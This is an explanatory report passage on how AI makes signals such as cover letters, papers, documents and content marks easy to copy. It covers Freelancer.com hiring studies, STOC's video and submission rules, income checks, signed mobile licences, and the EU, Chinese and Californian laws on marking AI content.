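The best evidence of the size of the liar's dividend comes from the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the reports misinformation raised support for the politicians more than apologising or staying silent did. The false claims worked against written reports but had little effect when people saw video.

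The result for video may no longer hold, because the team ran the experiments before realistic AI video was widely available, when viewers had less reason to believe a clip was fake. Microsoft's report lists the liar's dividend among 14 risks but does not measure it, so the current size of the effect for video is unknown.

Young and colleagues think that only a digital signature on the original file can reliably protect a real picture against claims that it is fake, but most witnesses don't have a device that adds one. The researchers also warn that people may become more suspicious of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. Someone who films a human rights abuse on an old phone could then have more trouble being believed, and the people in the video could more easily dismiss it as fake.

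## How institutions and laws respond to copied marks

When a mark becomes easy to copy, an institution that selects people or papers can change what applicants have to provide. Until it does, verifiers give the mark less weight, so even applicants who earned it honestly benefit less from it.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Job applications provide some of the best measurements of this effect. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short contracts by submitting a price and a brief letter. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a letter from the job advertisement and the worker's profile, and employers can't see who used it.

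The economists had a language model score letters on nine questions. Five, which counted double, covered tailoring, such as whether the writer understood the task. The other four covered general quality, such as grammar. A letter that nearly duplicated another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

To put a price on a good letter, the team estimated how an applicant's letter score and asking price affected the chance of being hired:

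value of one point = effect of one point on hiring / effect of one dollar on hiring

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of one extra point | $9.21 | $3.30 |
| Value of one standard deviation in letter score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of one standard deviation in reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher than another helped an applicant as much as asking for $25.67 less. By 2024, a one-standard-deviation advantage helped as much as asking for $14.85 less. The benefit of each additional point fell more, by almost two thirds, because scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points.

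Employers had good reason to stop relying on cover letters. Before ChatGPT, workers spent less than a minute and a half on an application on average, and the same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when they took longer. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the letter's tailoring score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, that association was about zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge that time from the letter. Letters from the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored lower.

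Only 14% of the later applications used the site's tool, although nobody knows how many workers used ChatGPT elsewhere. Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out, because employers couldn't tell which letters were written without AI.

AI may not explain all of these changes. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each letter less carefully. Galdin and Silbert tried to allow for this by counting only applications that an employer had probably looked at, judging by clicks. The timing also points to AI, because the letter's effect on hiring began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell again after the site introduced its tool.

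Reputation became more valuable over the same period. The site calculates the score mostly from a worker's past performance, so the score is more like a registry entry than a letter is. This helps workers with a long record and hurts newcomers, who sent 21% of applications in the later period, up from 13%.

### Who loses when letters mean nothing

Nobody measured the workers' ability, so the hiring data can't show whether employers ended up with worse workers. Galdin and Silbert used an economic model to estimate ability. They assumed that more capable workers find it easier to write a good letter, and inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the worker's price and time spent applying. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters.

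In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market, even counting the time they saved on letters. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

Able workers lose in the model partly because their costs tend to be somewhat higher, so they can't win by undercutting others. Their ratings and other visible details don't help much either, because they explain only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

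The simulation makes letters worthless, but real employers in 2024 still paid something for a good one, so the actual shift towards weaker workers may have been smaller. The simulation also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making weaker programmers better at their jobs.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and found that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer. The letters of workers who had previously written poorly improved most. This is compatible with the other results, because a better letter can help one worker while making everyone's letters a poorer guide to ability.

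*Labor market signals* (2026) reports no such gain in interview invitations, because AI mainly improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people, but they could act on that preference only while they could identify those letters.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview about his research, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can also make skill easier to see if skilled workers get much more out of it than unskilled ones, because the gap between their applications then grows. An employer who tested how well applicants work with AI might therefore learn more than one who read their letters.

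### Asking for evidence that is harder to copy

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces a similar problem with papers that may be correct. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI now makes it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding their own work. A strong paper used to be good evidence that its author could explain the work and answer questions about it. The conference needs speakers who can do this because one of its purposes is for researchers to learn from each other.

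For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submissions and no longer hides authors' names from reviewers. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare slides and edit the recording, but require an author to give the talk and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

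The video satisfies Spence's condition if preparing a talk takes an afternoon for a researcher who understands the proof and several weeks of study for one who doesn't. The public list of STOC submissions shows 1,665 papers, so watching one 25-minute video for each would take reviewers about 690 hours in total, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Most videos may go largely unwatched, but they could still deter authors who fear that a reviewer will watch theirs, just as occasional checks can discourage false citations.

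An author could pass this test by reading out an AI-written explanation, and reviewers can't ask a recording follow-up questions. A convincing AI video of the author would also make the speaker's appearance a surface mark that can be copied. A live interview would be much harder to fake, but it would take more of the reviewers' time.

The submission limit restricts volume but doesn't test anyone's understanding. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or more without new rules. Even with the new rules, it received more than 1,600. If they submitted five papers each, 333 people working alone could have produced that many. The total might have been higher without the limit, but no comparison shows by how much.

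ICLR, a large machine learning conference, generally limits authors to 20 papers each and allows only one from a new author, defined as someone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. This might stop people from flooding the conference under new names, but it also holds back a newcomer with two good papers. As on Freelancer.com, a track record becomes more valuable when the work is easier to produce.

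STOC's rules also have drawbacks for honest authors. Named submissions may encourage reviewers to favour famous researchers, and an author who speaks hesitantly could lose a place to a better presenter. STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors request an exception to any of the policies, which should help those who cannot record a talk.

### Getting the record from the issuer

A lender who distrusts a bank statement can check the applicant's finances through another source, where even a perfect forgery wouldn't help the applicant. In the United States, a borrower can sign a form that lets the lender get a summary of their tax return from the Internal Revenue Service. Lenders also buy income records from payroll databases, or ask applicants to connect their bank accounts through a data company.

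The issuer's record can still be wrong. A self-employed person might exaggerate their income on a tax return to get a bigger loan, but they would owe tax on money they never earned. At a tax rate of 25%, inventing $40,000 of income would add $10,000 to their tax bill, far more than it would cost to edit a statement.

Lenders must decide how to treat applicants for whom the source has no record, who may be recent immigrants or people paid in cash. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, 20 of them with forged documents, and that the source has no record for 10% of the 980 honest applicants. If the lender accepts paper documents from anyone without a record, all 20 forgers will choose that route. They will be 17% of the 118 people who submit paper, compared with 2% of all applicants. Refusing paper would stop the 20 forgers but also turn away 98 honest applicants.

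Checking income directly with a bank or payroll database can also reveal more than a lender needs. A lender may only want to know whether someone earns $4,000 a month, but a connected bank account can show what they spend at a pharmacy or give to a church. If a payroll database is wrong, an applicant may learn of the error only after being refused a loan, and may need weeks to correct it.

### Credentials that the issuer signs

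A signed digital credential lets the holder carry the issuer's record and show only part of it. Many US states issue mobile driving licences of this kind. The planned EU Digital Identity Wallet is a similar system, an app that can hold proof of identity, diplomas and other documents. A 2024 regulation gave member states until December 2026 to provide one.

When a licensing authority issues a mobile licence, the phone first creates a private key and sends the authority the matching public key. The authority then computes a hash for each field, such as name, birth date or "over 18", and signs the list of hashes:

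hash of a field = Hash(random number, field name, field value)

s = Sign(authority's private key, all the hashes, phone's public key, expiry date)

The random number protects fields that the holder doesn't show. Without it, a shop could recover a hidden birth date by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and looking for a match.

To buy alcohol, the holder agrees to share only the "over 18" field. The phone sends that field, its random number and the signed list of hashes, and uses its own key to sign a message tied to this exchange. The shop's reader checks that the field matches its hash, that a recognised authority signed the list and that the phone holds the right key. A licence file copied to another phone would fail the last check. A photograph of the licence on a screen would fail all three, but only if the shop uses a reader.

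The authority also needs a way to cancel a licence. It can let each copy expire after a few weeks and refuse to renew it, or publish a list with one bit for every licence, where 1 means cancelled. A list for 10 million licences is only 1.25 megabytes. A shop can download the whole list, so the authority doesn't learn whose licence the shop is checking. But the shop must update its list regularly, or it could accept a cancelled licence, as some C2PA validators accepted Nikon's revoked certificates.

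Someone who uses a forged birth certificate to get a real licence will still pass every check, and a thief who can unlock a stolen phone may too.

These systems exclude people who lack a suitable phone or whom the authority refuses to register. EU law makes the wallet voluntary and forbids disadvantaging those who don't use it, but the ban will be hard to enforce if the alternative is a long queue at a single office. Wallet users may face more requests for identification, because websites that once required none can now demand a verified age or name at almost no cost. The EU requires organisations to register which data they intend to request.

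Two shops could also recognise the same customer by comparing the signed list of hashes, even if neither asked for a name. An authority can prevent this by issuing a batch of copies with different random numbers and phone keys, each for a single use. The authority can still recognise a copy if a shop passes it on.

Direct checks and signed credentials both depend on an issuer that knows the relevant fact. Publishers can look up a reference before penalising an author for inventing it, and a licensing authority knows who may drive. But no institution records who understands a new proof or which freelancer will work hard, so STOC and employers on Freelancer.com still have to judge people by what they produce.

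### What the law requires of AI marks

Recent laws on marking AI content deal mainly with unmarked content. They vary in how much they address false marks.

| Rule | Must AI content carry a mark? | What it says about removal | What it says about forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Marks must be "robust" | Doesn't mention it |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually two | Companies must test for it | Companies must test for it |
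| China's 2025 labelling rules | Yes | Nobody may do it maliciously | Nobody may do it maliciously |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Yes, for images, video and audio from large providers | Marks must be very hard to remove | No specific requirement |

Article 50(2) has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duty now covers both old and new systems. Providers must make their marks effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. A company could reasonably read "robust" to mean only that a mark must survive compression and cropping, not that it must be hard for a forger to copy.

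The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is more demanding, and generally requires companies that sign it to put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark in images, audio and video. Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says that no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata.

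The code also tells companies to test their marks against both copying and removal, and to measure whether they can detect a mark that someone has altered "to misrepresent the origin of the content". This comes close to requiring resistance to forgery, but the code sets no maximum success rate for forgers. Companies can also decide which attacks count as realistic, and can use their own tests until regulators recognise common ones.

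Another weakness is that a company's marking methods are judged together under the code. A company might argue that the combination resists forgery well because signed metadata does, even though a forger can add the watermark to a real photograph and leave out the metadata. Most uploads remove metadata anyway, so its absence would not make anyone suspicious.

Companies must keep their signing keys secret, except in software that runs on the user's own computer and cannot protect a key. Signatures from such software are weaker evidence because the user could extract the key.

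The code also protects detector results from forgery. Users must be able to download a signed copy of a result that includes a hash of the file they checked, so nobody can attach the result to a different picture. The result must state whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another method. This requirement is less strict than Microsoft's advice to show the public only high-confidence results, but it could help people avoid treating a watermark as proof that a whole picture is fake.

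Signed metadata could expose the people who make or appear in a picture. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that a draft of the code gave no guidance on personal data in such metadata. Under the final version, companies are to leave out sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

Signing the code is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, but the Commission says enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

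China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI providers to add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check the metadata for this label and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so.

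Unlike Article 50(2), the ban covers ordinary users as well as AI companies. But it relies on punishment, which may not deter an anonymous forger. Hidden watermarks are only encouraged, so a forger may just need a metadata editor to put a false label on a real photograph. A platform that finds the label would then mark the photograph as AI-generated.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure that names the provider and the system, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. This requirement addresses only removal, and a watermark that survives heavy editing can also be easy to copy onto another picture. By contrast, AB 489, the state's law on chatbots and health licences, directly forbids false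 claims of authority.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start of SB 942 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance information they find in a file, if it follows a widely adopted standard. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users mark a picture as captured by the device. Forgers have more to gain from copying that mark than from copying an AI label, because the mark could make a fake photograph look real.
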